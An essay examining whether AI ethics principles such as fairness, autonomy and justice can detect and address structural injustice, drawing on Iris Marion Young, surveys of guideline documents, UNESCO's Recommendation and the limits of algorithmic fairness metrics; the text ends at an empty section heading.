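# How far AI ethics principles address structural injustice

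## What is structural injustice, and what would it take for a principle to address it?

AI ethics principles are lists of general values that governments, companies and professional bodies publish to guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Under most of these lists, AI systems should do good, avoid harm, treat people fairly, leave them in charge of their own decisions, and work in ways that someone can explain. Critics object that these values express a narrow part of Western moral theory, which focuses mainly on what an identifiable agent does to an identifiable victim. They argue that people who rely on the lists will miss structural injustice, which social arrangements can produce without an identifiable wrongdoer. Examples include systemic discrimination, the legacies of colonialism, and large differences in people's power to act. Most later writers on structural injustice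 start from the work of the American political theorist Iris Marion Young.

### Sandy

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who has to leave her run-down apartment in an American city because a developer is turning the building into condominiums. At first she hardly minds, because the rent was too high and she spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. But the few apartments near the mall are very expensive, most of the cheaper suburban ones are on the far side of the city, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She puts her savings into a down payment on a car, and after two months of searching she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work. The landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, as landlords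 there typically do. With her savings spent, she can't pay it, and she and her children now face homelessness.

Nobody in the story breaks a rule or treats Sandy badly, and an agent at the apartment-finding service even goes out of his way to help. Young still holds that Sandy suffers an injustice, and argues by elimination. Sandy is not at fault, since she works steadily, looks after her children and keeps to the accepted rules. Her situation is also not bad luck like a lightning strike, because anyone could predict that a city with a healthy property market and no large-scale non-profit housing will have too few decent homes that people on low wages can afford. Young concludes that the causes are social and lie in the normal working of markets, planning, lending and land-use regulation. She admits that some readers will contest the argument, and says in a footnote that she has no space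 to defend its main distinction, between what society causes and what is bad luck.

### Structure and injustice

Young defines structure as a confluence of "institutional rules and interactive routines, mobilization of resources, and physical structures". In Sandy's case, the deposit is a rule, her savings are a resource, and the highways and rail lines that earlier planners laid down limit where she can live and still get to work. The routines are harder to see. Families move to the suburbs because everyone regards them as safer and more comfortable. As a result, schools and shops there improve and parts of the inner city lose money, which makes the belief true. Sandy holds this belief too, though it helps to price her out. A social structure consists of the rules, routines, resources and physical conditions that open some options to people and close others, and it lasts only as long as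 people go on acting within it.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) defines structural injustice as a situation in which the combined actions of people in institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and exercise their capacities, while letting others dominate or giving them abundant resources. Her posthumous 2011 book, quoted in *Two forms of responsibility* (Beck, 2020), changes the last part of the definition. It describes those who benefit as having a wide range of opportunities to develop and exercise their capacities, so the definition compares what people are able to do more than what they own.

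Young contrasts this with two more familiar wrongs, the wrongful act of an individual and the openly repressive policy of a state. If the landlord had turned Sandy away out of contempt for single mothers, she would have a complaint against him. If the government had bulldozed her home, as Robert Mugabe's government did to shantytowns in Zimbabwe (Young's own example), she would have a complaint against the policy and its makers. In both cases the remedy is to stop the culprit. In Young's story, stopping the landlord would not help Sandy, because a different landlord would have asked for the same deposit.

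A structure can have bad results that are not unjust. Jonathan Wolff, in the opening chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), gives the example of millions of shoppers who switch to buying online, which takes trade from existing shops. The shopkeepers lose out, but it is far from clear that those who still make a decent profit have suffered an injustice. Wolff therefore sets four conditions for structural injustice: a social structure, some mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard that harm as unjust. The most obvious reason is that the harm falls on people who were already badly off, as Sandy was. Wolff also doubts that others must always gain from the injustice. People can lose disastrously from a structure that benefits others only a little.

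Structural injustice raises what Estlund (2020) calls the culprit problem, the question of how there can be a wrong with no wrongdoer. One response is to look harder for culprits, as Virginia Mantouvalou, a professor of labour law, does in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) on the Blog of the APA. Young says little about the law in Sandy's city, and Mantouvalou suspects that the rules on eviction and welfare are a major cause of Sandy's situation, for which the state could be held responsible. Maeve McKeown, who co-edited the volume containing Wolff's chapter, calls structural injustice "pure" only when nobody could foresee it or can remedy it. She calls it "avoidable" when powerful agents could remedy it but don't, and "deliberate" when they keep it going because they benefit. McKeown considers homelessness avoidable, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) puts the injustices of AI benchmarking,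 the practice of scoring AI systems on standard tests, in the same class.

These are fair corrections to Young. Sandy's case is still a structural injustice rather than an ordinary wrong, because punishing her landlord would leave the next tenant in the same position. But the corrections mean that someone may have the power to change the structure, and a principle that doesn't apply to them is incomplete.

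### Explaining by structure

A structural explanation accounts for an outcome by features of the social setting, such as norms, prices and distances, rather than by the choices or character of particular people. Sandy's own decisions, especially about the car, are part of why she lost her home, but they don't explain why the city always has people in her position. When there are too few affordable homes, someone will go without, however well each person plans.

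Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, apply this to an algorithm that American hospitals used to identify patients whose complex needs called for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that the algorithm selected Black patients less often than white patients who were just as ill. Its designers had made medical spending the target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict, and it predicted spending accurately for both groups. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients at every level of need, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

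Himmelreich and Lim collect several hypotheses for why spending on Black patients is lower. Medical staff may respond less to Black patients because of unexamined stereotypes. In many parts of the country, white patients live closer to medical facilities. Black Americans also trust the medical system less than other groups, and may seek less care. None of these explanations requires a doctor or programmer to be racist. Each specifies a causal mechanism that travel times or survey data could disprove. They therefore avoid the sceptics' complaint that talk of structure is a way of not naming a causal mechanism, though that complaint is fair about loose uses of the word.

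Himmelreich and Lim add that the causes that started a disadvantage may differ from those that maintain it now, and that reformers need to find the ones that maintain it. They also warn against judging each disadvantage on its own. A missed referral may make little difference to one patient's health, but it adds to many other small losses.

### The principles and the theories behind them

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, reduced 47 principles from six prominent documents to five: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice, and explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which member governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, includes a similar range of principles, among them well-being,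 human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. A commentary on the revision, *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, explicitly lists social justice among the values that AI developers and users should respect.

The lists draw on a few bodies of theory. Their concern with autonomy comes mainly from Immanuel Kant and liberal political thought. Kant held that people can govern themselves by reason, so nobody may treat them merely as a means to someone else's ends. Liberals conclude that adults should run their own lives, so they give great weight to consent.

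Beneficence and non-maleficence are closest to consequentialism, the view that the right act or policy is the one with the best results. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, adds up everyone's gains and losses and counts each person equally. This adding is contentious, and Himmelreich and Lim illustrate why with a case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is in agony after an accident in a television station, and rescuers can spare him an hour of pain only by cutting off a football match that millions are enjoying.

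The standard modern source on distributive justice, the part of justice that concerns who gets which benefits and burdens, is John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He answered that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair access to positions, and economic inequality only where it helps the worst off. He applied these rules to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its major institutions taken together, so mainstream theory does have a notion of structure. Young begins from Rawls's phrase but objects that he says little about what a structure is.

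Tom Beauchamp and James Childress drew on all these traditions for medical ethics. Their four principles of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice let doctors reason about a hard case without first agreeing on a moral theory. Floridi and Cowls adopted these four principles and added explicability.

"Mainstream" here means the theories that AI ethics uses most, not Western thought as a whole. Much of the disagreement is between Western philosophers. Young taught at the University of Chicago and based her idea of structure on the work of Jean-Paul Sartre and the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Peter Blau. She also draws on Onora O'Neill, a leading Kantian, to argue that people owe justice to distant strangers.

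### Three tests and three hard cases

Three questions are more useful for assessing a principle than whether it mentions "social justice": can someone who applies it detect the injustice, can they explain how it arises and persists, and does the principle tell a particular person or body what to do? These questions follow the objections that *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) raises against ideal theory, which starts from a model of a just society and measures how far the real one falls short.

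An audit can miss structural injustice when it leaves out the social conditions that produce it. Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, observe that researchers who audit AI systems mostly compare people by race, sex or age, often with a fairness metric (a statistical condition on a model's outputs or errors across groups). Such a comparison treats two Black women of the same age as the same case, even if they live in districts with very different hospitals.

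Explanation matters because the same gap can have different causes. Someone who thinks a just society would be race-blind may decide to pursue it by ending every race-conscious policy, including affirmative action. Fazelpour and Lipton, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, reply that it is far from clear this would work in a society where racial treatment produced the gaps. Tang and colleagues give the example of a zip code, which may predict disadvantage well but is not something a city can improve, unlike the school funding or air quality within it.

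Ideal theorists often assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires, so they give a hospital manager little guidance on how to act when suppliers and colleagues do not. Young proposes a social connection model, in which everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares the duty to change it.

A principle may fail a test because the theory behind it is wrong or because its wording is too vague to decide a case. Even if both are sound, it may fail because nobody has both the power and the duty to apply it. These failures need different repairs, since a better theory won't help if no one has to obey the principle.

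Systemic discrimination is group disadvantage that many institutions and practices jointly maintain, with or without prejudiced individuals. Wolff quotes the classic statement of it, from Kwame Ture and Charles Hamilton's *Black Power* (1967). When white terrorists bombed a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, most of society deplored it, but when five hundred Black babies died each year in the same city for lack of proper food, shelter and medical facilities, society ignored it or could do nothing useful. People overlook such harm partly because, as Young remarks in *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), many reserve the word "oppression" for tyranny, such as apartheid in South Africa. An AI principle has difficulty addressing structural injustice because its user normally looks at one system. The hospital algorithm's designers could have found the racial gap and chosen a better target variable,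 but they could not have changed where the hospitals were.

Unequal agency, meaning differences in people's real power to choose, refuse, be heard and shape the systems that affect them, is hard to detect. Mantouvalou gives the example of Toni, a British care worker whose employment agency gives her irregular hours and no pay for travel between clients. She leaves to look for something better and claims benefits, but the benefits office tells her to apply for all suitable work, including agency jobs, or lose the money, so she goes back. Because Toni agreed to each step, a check for consent alone would miss the problem. Explaining her position requires looking at employment and welfare law, which legislators can change but the designers of any software that matches her to vacancies cannot. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the capacity to make or delegate decisions is unequal across society,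 but they discuss the consequences under justice and treat autonomy as a balance between humans and machines.

Colonial legacies show that the causes of structural injustice can be distant in time and place. Scholars use "coloniality" for patterns of power, knowledge and economic control that outlast formal colonial rule. In Browne and McKeown's edited volume, Catherine Lu discusses Mary Johns, an Indigenous woman whose murder in 1982 later became a focal point of Canada's inquiry into missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. Lu thinks punishing such killers is important but insufficient, because the conditions that expose Indigenous women to violence remain. In the same book, Alison Jaggar and Theresa Tobin point to a less visible legacy, the suppression of non-Western languages and ways of thinking. This can make injustice harder to detect, because the people best placed to recognise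 it may have the least standing to describe it. An explanation of such injustice has to connect a past that no living person chose with the institutions that continue its effects.

Deciding who owes duties to whom is even harder when the people concerned live under different governments. Rawls assumed that duties of justice hold among the members of a single society. Young replies that they arise wherever people's actions shape the conditions under which others live. She points to trade, where the American retailer J.C. Penney alone dealt with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. If Rawls is right, an AI company may owe humane treatment, but not fair terms, to people abroad who label its data or are affected by its products.

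## Where do AI ethics principles come from, and whose moral theory do they express?

The four principles that Beauchamp and Childress wrote for medicine reached AI largely through *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), which set out the framework of a European initiative of the same name. The paper's thirteen authors included academics in Oxford, Delft and Umeå, and people from the technology company Naver and the trade association Digital Europe. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they added a fifth principle, explicability, because an AI system, unlike a drug, can be opaque in what it does.

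The medical origin of these principles matters because a doctor deals with individual patients. She can ask whether a treatment will help a patient, whether it may hurt him and whether he agrees to it, and only the principle of justice requires her to consider anyone else. The designers of the American hospital algorithm never met the people it ranked, and no single referral would have shown them that anything was wrong. Researchers found the gap between Black and white patients only by comparing many patients.

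The principles also favour some moral theories over others. In *Navigating the Nexus of ethical standards and moral values*, a review of research on how people interact with AI, Hammerschmidt (2025) links the standards set by policymakers and developers to utilitarianism and to deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules and whose best-known defender is Kant. She links virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character, to the judgement of individuals. One likely reason, given in *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), is that officials can measure outcomes and write duties into law, but can't measure good character or legislate it. If that is right, the narrow choice of theory may be due as much to the format of the principles as to Western culture.

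The list format can't explain everything, though, because a list could also include what care ethics and pragmatism call for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on care ethics, which centres on people's responsibility for one another, to call for attention to the vulnerable. John Dewey's pragmatism leads to trial schemes, monitoring and commitments to act on evidence.

### Eighty-four documents

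The best-known survey of lists of AI ethics principles is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They started from four web pages that link to collections of guidelines, searched Google for six phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and followed up the references in the documents they found. They added new documents until 23 April 2019. They included only documents that came from an institution, stated an ethical position on AI, and were in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. One researcher tagged the resulting 84 documents, and 1,180 of the 3,457 tags concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 tags into eleven groups.

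| Value | Documents (of 84) | Examples of terms in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, redress, distribution |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
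| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No value appeared in every document, and solidarity, the value closest to a concern with structure, appeared in the fewest. The documents that Jobin and colleagues cite for it call for a strong social safety net, redistribution of the benefits of AI and respect for vulnerable groups. They come from bodies such as a global federation of trade unions, the South Korean government, a Finnish ministry and two European expert groups, and none comes from a company. One of the expert groups, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, came close to the critics' own complaint when it warned in an official document that data practices focused on individuals could undermine solidarity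 in favour of "radical individualism".

The high score for justice is less encouraging than it looks, because most issuers wrote about justice as fairness and the prevention of unwanted bias. Companies wrote much less about discrimination than about either. Some issuers also asked for government action, a right of redress or more attention to how AI's benefits are shared. The documents mostly described harm as discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, though a few mentioned long-term damage to social well-being.

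The table matches bioethics closely partly because of how the reviewers defined their groups. They relied on the literature of normative ethics, so they counted a call for peace or for the common good as beneficence. Someone who started from Young's theory might have sorted some of the same passages under domination or unequal opportunity. The table is therefore better evidence of which topics the issuers raised than of which theory they held.

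Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, the United States and the United Kingdom issued 34, and EU institutions and member states other than the UK issued 19. Japan issued four, while India, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Canada, Iceland and Norway issued one each. African and South American countries took part only through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues' search would have missed documents in Spanish, Portuguese or Chinese, but they still thought the imbalance risked neglecting "local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness".

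### Later counts

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, repeated the exercise with 200 documents and did read those three languages. The imbalance remained. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany supplied 102 of the documents, while South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5%. Two-thirds of the documents' identifiable authors were men.

*Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, an analysis of 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022, initially looked for solidarity but left it out of its final list of seventeen principles. Labour rights were added during the analysis, though they appear in only 19.5% of the guidelines, against 75.5% for fairness and 82.5% for transparency. The addition does less to support a structural view than it might seem to, because most of the documents that discuss workers focus on technological unemployment and usually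 propose retraining. Labour law and bargaining power also shape what work people can get and on what terms. A retrained worker still has to find an employer who wants the new skill, and the terms on offer may be no better.

The most recent comparable count, in *Ethics Without Teeth?*, covers 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, 45 of them national and nine from international bodies such as the OECD and the EU. Their common core is societal well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy. The headline figure of 100% for these four compares the principles found in more than half of a region's declarations with those found in more than half of the international ones. Not every declaration contains all four. Among the European declarations, for example, fairness appears in 75% and privacy in 50%.

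Autonomy appears in more than 75% of the African declarations and 13% of the European ones, which is surprising because critics usually treat it as the most Western and liberal of the principles. The number of declarations per region is small, a single researcher did the coding, and the coding records only whether a word is on a country's list. "Autonomy" may also mean different things in different regions. Corrêa and colleagues put personal freedom of choice and a nation's technological self-sufficiency in the same category, and a government that worries about dependence on foreign companies may mean the second.

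### What authorship can and cannot show

Critics often infer what the principles can express from who wrote them. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) trace this connection through Western ethics, which they say has looked for principles free of any particular culture or history while taking the privileged white Western man as its standard human being. They therefore find it unsurprising that AI ethics, which builds on this philosophy, also leaves out what Black feminists, care ethicists, and African and Asian philosophers say about power.

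This inference is weak because people can use an idea for purposes its inventors never had. The warning about "radical individualism" came from Europe, as did AI4People, the framework that carried bioethics into AI. According to the political scientist Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, AI4People itself calls for addressing structural inequalities through the design and use of AI. If so, principles that come from bioethics can still express concern about structural injustice.

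The spread of the principles around the world does not show that they are universal, though their defenders sometimes argue that it does. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing, found that 110 of the publications it sampled referred to ethical guidelines, and more than half of these cited European ones. In 2019 the G20 governments, which include China, India, Brazil and South Africa, adopted the OECD's five principles almost unchanged. These scholars and governments may have found the principles convincing, but a country that wants to trade with Europe and America has reasons to use their vocabulary whatever it thinks of their philosophy. Critics who take coloniality to include control over what counts as knowledge would also expect the principles to be widely borrowed.

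Authorship is better evidence about what the principles omit. A company has little reason to call for a stronger safety net that its taxes would help fund, whereas a trade union has good reason to. This fits the counts on solidarity and suggests that the kind of institution matters at least as much as the country. The Finnish ministry and an American software company are both Western, but only the ministry wanted to redistribute the benefits of AI. The absence of poorer countries probably has a similar effect, leaving out topics that their representatives would have raised. Such absences are a reason to look for missing topics, which can be added without first replacing Kant's moral theory.

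### UNESCO's Recommendation

If wider authorship makes a difference, it should show in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. UN India's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the approach as "multicultural and evolving" and says it gives societies a basis "to accept or reject AI technologies". The option to reject is unusual, because most lists of principles take it for granted that somebody will build the system and give guidance only on how.

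The ten principles, which include doing no harm, safety, privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness and human oversight, are mostly familiar. The policy chapters that follow are more distinctive. By Cupać's account, the chapter on gender requires that AI not worsen the wage gap or women's unequal representation in certain professions. It also calls on governments to bring women and girls into AI development, support them as entrepreneurs and promote gender diversity in research and industry.

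A wage gap, for example, results from the combined actions of many employers, schools and families. Checking an AI system against this chapter therefore requires knowledge of conditions outside the system, which checking only for unequal error rates does not. The chapter is also addressed to governments, which can change some of those conditions. This makes it much more useful than the word "fairness" alone for detecting the injustice and deciding who should act.

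It is harder to say whether the wider membership made the difference. Among the documents Cupać compares, gender appears only once in the OECD's Recommendation, in a clause on reducing "economic, social, gender, and other inequalities", and not at all in the two texts on advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. But she finds that later documents are generally more explicit about gender than early ones. The EU's AI Act, which only Europeans negotiated, covers gender equality in its rules for high-risk and minimal-risk systems. Lawmakers may have learned as much from well-publicised failures, such as the hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women's applications, as they did from a more diverse membership.

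### Harm to one person and harm to a group

Cupać worries more about risk-based governance, a method many of the newer documents share, than about their vocabulary. Under this method, officials or companies identify the harms a system may cause, judge how serious and likely they are, and set safeguards to match. It suits separate, countable harms. She contrasts the individual harm to a businesswoman whose profile a search engine ranks too low with the systemic harm when recommendation algorithms consistently under-represent women in professional life. An assessor looking for individual harms may rate each case as minor and never add the cases up. Himmelreich and Lim's warning about small losses that accumulate applies here too.

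Cupać takes this criticism from earlier legal scholarship and leaves the detailed analysis of regulatory models to later research, so she argues about how such models tend to work without measuring what they miss. Her description of the AI Act partly answers the criticism. The Act classes most uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, public services and law enforcement as high-risk, partly because AI there may perpetuate historical patterns of inequality. Legislators can therefore take structural injustice into account when they decide which areas to regulate. The problem remains when an employer has to assess one hiring tool and looks for the harm that tool will do by itself.

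Few of the documents address how race, class and gender combine. Cupać names UNESCO's Recommendation and AI4People as exceptions. A system can pass separate checks for women and for Black people and still fail Black women. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed this in 2018 when they found that commercial facial recognition systems misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

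### What AI ethicists write about

Official lists are only part of AI ethics, and the critics' charge might apply more fairly to them than to the field as a whole. Birhane and colleagues divide the field into three categories, which they acknowledge overlap: work in Western canonical philosophy, work that uses mathematics and statistics, and critical studies of data and algorithms. They examined papers from the first four years (2018–2021) of FAccT and AIES, the field's two leading conferences. Two people independently annotated 91% of the 526 papers in the analysis by reading the abstract, introduction and conclusion, and they agreed very closely.

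Of the papers, 52% dealt with an existing technology, a particular group or a specific social setting. The annotators also graded how seriously each paper took the unequal effects of algorithms. They rated 40% "agnostic", meaning that the paper mentioned no effect on people or groups, and 31% "weak", meaning that it mentioned unequal effects only in passing. Another 17% discussed unequal effects substantially but not as their main focus. Only 37% of the weak papers named the people affected, compared with 89% of the papers whose main focus was unequal effects.

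The share of agnostic papers fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share with a substantial or central interest in unequal effects rose from 12% to 37%. The survey ends in 2021, so the field may look different now if the trend continued.

The survey is weaker evidence about moral theory than about attention. Birhane and colleagues did not grade the three categories separately, so we cannot tell from their numbers whether philosophers trained on Kant neglect marginalised groups more than statisticians do. Their scheme also counts thought experiments as a mark of abstraction, although Young made her case through a story about an invented woman, which works because of concrete details like the rental market, a bus journey and a deposit.

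On closer reading, Birhane and colleagues found that many of the papers used data on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and tried to make its predictions fairer. Most did not examine how the data came about or why the police are more likely to focus on some communities. Birhane and colleagues also criticise a mathematical study of affirmative action in college admissions, whose authors stated that they did not attempt to correct for "historical forces". Past exclusion is a large part of the reason for affirmative action, so a model that omits it can't show whether the policy is just, although a modeller may fairly leave it out to study one mechanism.

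In the more recent *An overview of AI ethics*, Groen, Sharon and Becker (2026) object that most overviews look only at principles and guidelines. They find three approaches in the wider literature and see strengths and weaknesses in each. Writers who work with principles treat moral concerns as universal and fixed, so the same list can be used in different settings. Others study lived realities, meaning what happens between people and AI systems in everyday practice. A third group studies power structures, meaning the cultural, political and economic setting in which companies develop AI.

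The hospital algorithm shows why the approaches need each other. The principle of justice gives a reason to object to the racial gap. Interviews with patients could test whether distrust keeps some of them away from care, and research on power could explain who decided to use spending as a measure of need. These findings would not make the principle false, but without them someone applying it may not know there is anything to object to.

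Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, is more favourable to the principles. He argues that many classic criticisms are misplaced because the critics judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. This is a reasonable defence of a paper meant to clarify the word "autonomy". It is less convincing for a government that publishes a list of principles as a guide to the just use of AI, because addressing social injustice is then one of the government's own goals.

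### Wrong theory, vague wording or no enforcement

Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, objects most directly to the moral theory behind AI ethics. He wants ethics to give up its "liberalist fetishising of the individual moral agent" and teach people to question power structures. He argues that AI depends on the shared habits of everyone who uses digital media, so ethics should not focus on the choices of one user or one engineer. Waelen (2022), in *Why AI ethics is a critical theory*, shares his interest in power but keeps the principles. She thinks the common ones can already be read as being about power and emancipation. Privacy, for example, limits what a company can do with what it knows about someone. If her reading works, the theory behind the principles needs to be made explicit rather than replaced.

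Others object that the principles hardly express a moral theory at all. *Ethics Without Teeth?* summarises Luke Munn's criticism that many of them are meaningless because people dispute what they mean or cannot apply them coherently. Brent Mittelstadt argues that they are presented as guides to action but contain few specific recommendations, and that they avoid the political disagreements over words such as "fairness". The examples support his criticism. In the Montreal Declaration, well-being means better health and living conditions for the people who use a system. The Australian framework speaks of "net benefit", which requires only that the benefits exceed the costs. A system that helps millions a little and makes a poor minority worse off could pass the Australian test.

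Principles can also conflict, and a list of them doesn't specify which should take priority. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) gives the example of transparency and privacy. Jobin and colleagues point to a conflict between fairness and privacy that matters more for structural injustice: developers who want to remove bias ask for larger and more diverse datasets, while privacy requires that people control their own data. The burden falls on the groups missing from the data, because they would have to hand over more of their own.

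The complaint that AI ethics principles are vague is compatible with the complaint that they express a narrow moral theory, because somebody has to decide what the principles mean. If "justice" is vague enough to mean anything, it can mean what Young meant by it, but it can also be interpreted more narrowly. According to *Ethics Without Teeth?*, some scholars find "fairness" and "accountability" so vague that organisations can interpret them to suit their existing incentives. A company that already tests its products for bias, for example, will probably decide that fairness means passing the test. The practical remedy is to write the wider meaning down, as UNESCO's member states did for gender.

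Clearer wording would not answer the complaint that nobody has to follow AI ethics principles. Munn calls them "toothless" for this reason, and Himmelreich and Lim also criticise the lack of enforcement. Corrêa and colleagues found that 98% of the 200 documents they reviewed were guidelines without legal force. Even among those that governments issued, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Cupać identifies the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the main exceptions. Where neither applies, she argues, organisations tend to set gender equality aside when it clashes with their commercial interests, regulators often lack the expertise to investigate, and the people affected may not know their rights. UNESCO's chapter on the wage gap does well on content, but a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

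Enforcing a principle can achieve only what the principle requires and what the person responsible is able to do. *AI through the looking glass*, an empirical study of the structural challenges that AI raises, found that many of these challenges are beyond designers' control, although ethics guidelines often focus on designers' responsibility. For example, fining the makers of the hospital algorithm would not have changed where hospitals are located.

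## Can an algorithm be fair and still leave structural injustice in place?

Developers usually apply the principle of fairness by choosing a fairness metric, computing it for each group of people the model affects, and comparing the results. Whether a model that passes this comparison can still leave structural injustice in place depends on what the metric measures.

### Calibration, errors and selection

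Suppose a model gives each person a score S, and an official uses the score to make a decision D, with D = 1 for the people the official selects and D = 0 for the rest. Y is the outcome the developers want to predict, with Y = 1 if it happens. P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) is the proportion of people in group A with score s for whom Y = 1.

A model is calibrated across groups A and B if the same score goes with the same frequency of the outcome in both:

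P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s

If 60% of the people in group A with a score of 8 reoffend, then 60% of the people in group B with that score must also reoffend. When the model predicts an amount, such as medical cost, the average amount must be the same in both groups for people with the same score.

Equal error rates, or "equalised odds", compare people whose outcomes were the same:

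P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, B)

The first line covers false positives, such as people the court treats as dangerous but who never reoffend. The second line covers false negatives. A weaker condition requires only the second line. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) lists it as "equal opportunity".

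Equal selection rates leave the outcome out altogether:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls this condition statistical parity and says that it and equalised odds were among the first conditions researchers used.

The best-known dispute over these metrics concerns COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) recounts that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more than one and a half times as likely as Black defendants to have been labelled low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. ProPublica's critics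 replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that about the same percentage of Black and white defendants reoffended at each score. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because a calibrated tool that makes mistakes will generally have unequal error rates when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

In an invented example, a tool sorts the members of two groups into a high-risk class, of whom 60% reoffend, and a low-risk class, of whom 20% do. These percentages are the same in both groups, but the tool labels 60 of group A's 100 members high-risk and only 20 of group B's 100. Of the 56 people in group A who don't reoffend, 24 (43%) are labelled high-risk, compared with 8 of the 72 (11%) in group B. Moving the cut-off or relabelling some people could equalise these error rates, but the same label would then correspond to different reoffending rates in the two groups.

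None of the three formulas can explain why the recorded rates differ. Courts have records of arrests, not of crimes, and arrest rates can differ from crime rates. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research from Seattle, where the police concentrated on certain areas and so were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did the same. A tool can be perfectly calibrated for arrests in such a city and still overestimate how much crime the city's Black residents commit.

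### A fair loan for Mandy

Kasirzadeh argues that fairness metrics have a more basic problem than their conflicts with one another, because they address only how goods are distributed across groups. These may be material goods, such as jobs, or what she calls computational goods, such as accurate predictions. Most metrics therefore imply a view about distributive justice, even if the computer scientists who wrote them never said so, and several come directly from attempts to formalize Rawls's ideas mathematically. But structural injustice arises from the processes that put people in need, and a better distribution at the end of those processes does not change them.

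Kasirzadeh gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two in a fast-growing city. A large technology company has moved in, its well-paid staff are buying up property, and rents have risen so far that some workers sleep under road bypasses. Mandy's landlord evicts her so he can renovate and charge more, and every other landlord is doing the same. She applies for a bank loan, which an algorithm now allocates. Under public pressure, the company has agreed to offer low-interest loans, and its ethicists have made the algorithm satisfy an equal opportunity metric. Mandy gets the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has "operationalized social justice". She still can't afford the rent, and Kasirzadeh expects her to sink into debt and end up worse off.

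Mandy's debt is the least convincing part of the story. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. It doesn't require anyone to lend to a person who can't repay, so if Mandy is ruined, careless lending is as much at fault as the metric. But Kasirzadeh's argument would hold even if Mandy repaid every instalment. Rents would go on rising, landlords would evict the next tenant, and if nobody built more homes, the extra borrowing might even push prices up. The metric captures none of this, because it includes only groups, decisions and outcomes.

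Mandy's case also differs from Sandy's because one participant, the company, is very powerful. It helps drive up the rents and also decides where to test for fairness, and it naturally tests the loans. Kasirzadeh describes this risk as ethics washing, in which a minor mathematical change to an algorithm passes for a solution to the wider problem.

The distribution of loans still matters. Kasirzadeh cites an investigation which found that American lenders were 40% to 80% more likely to turn down non-white applicants than comparable white ones, and over 250% more likely in some cities. A fairer algorithm greatly helps people whom lenders have refused for no good reason. She accepts this, and treats distributive and structural justice as complements.

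### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

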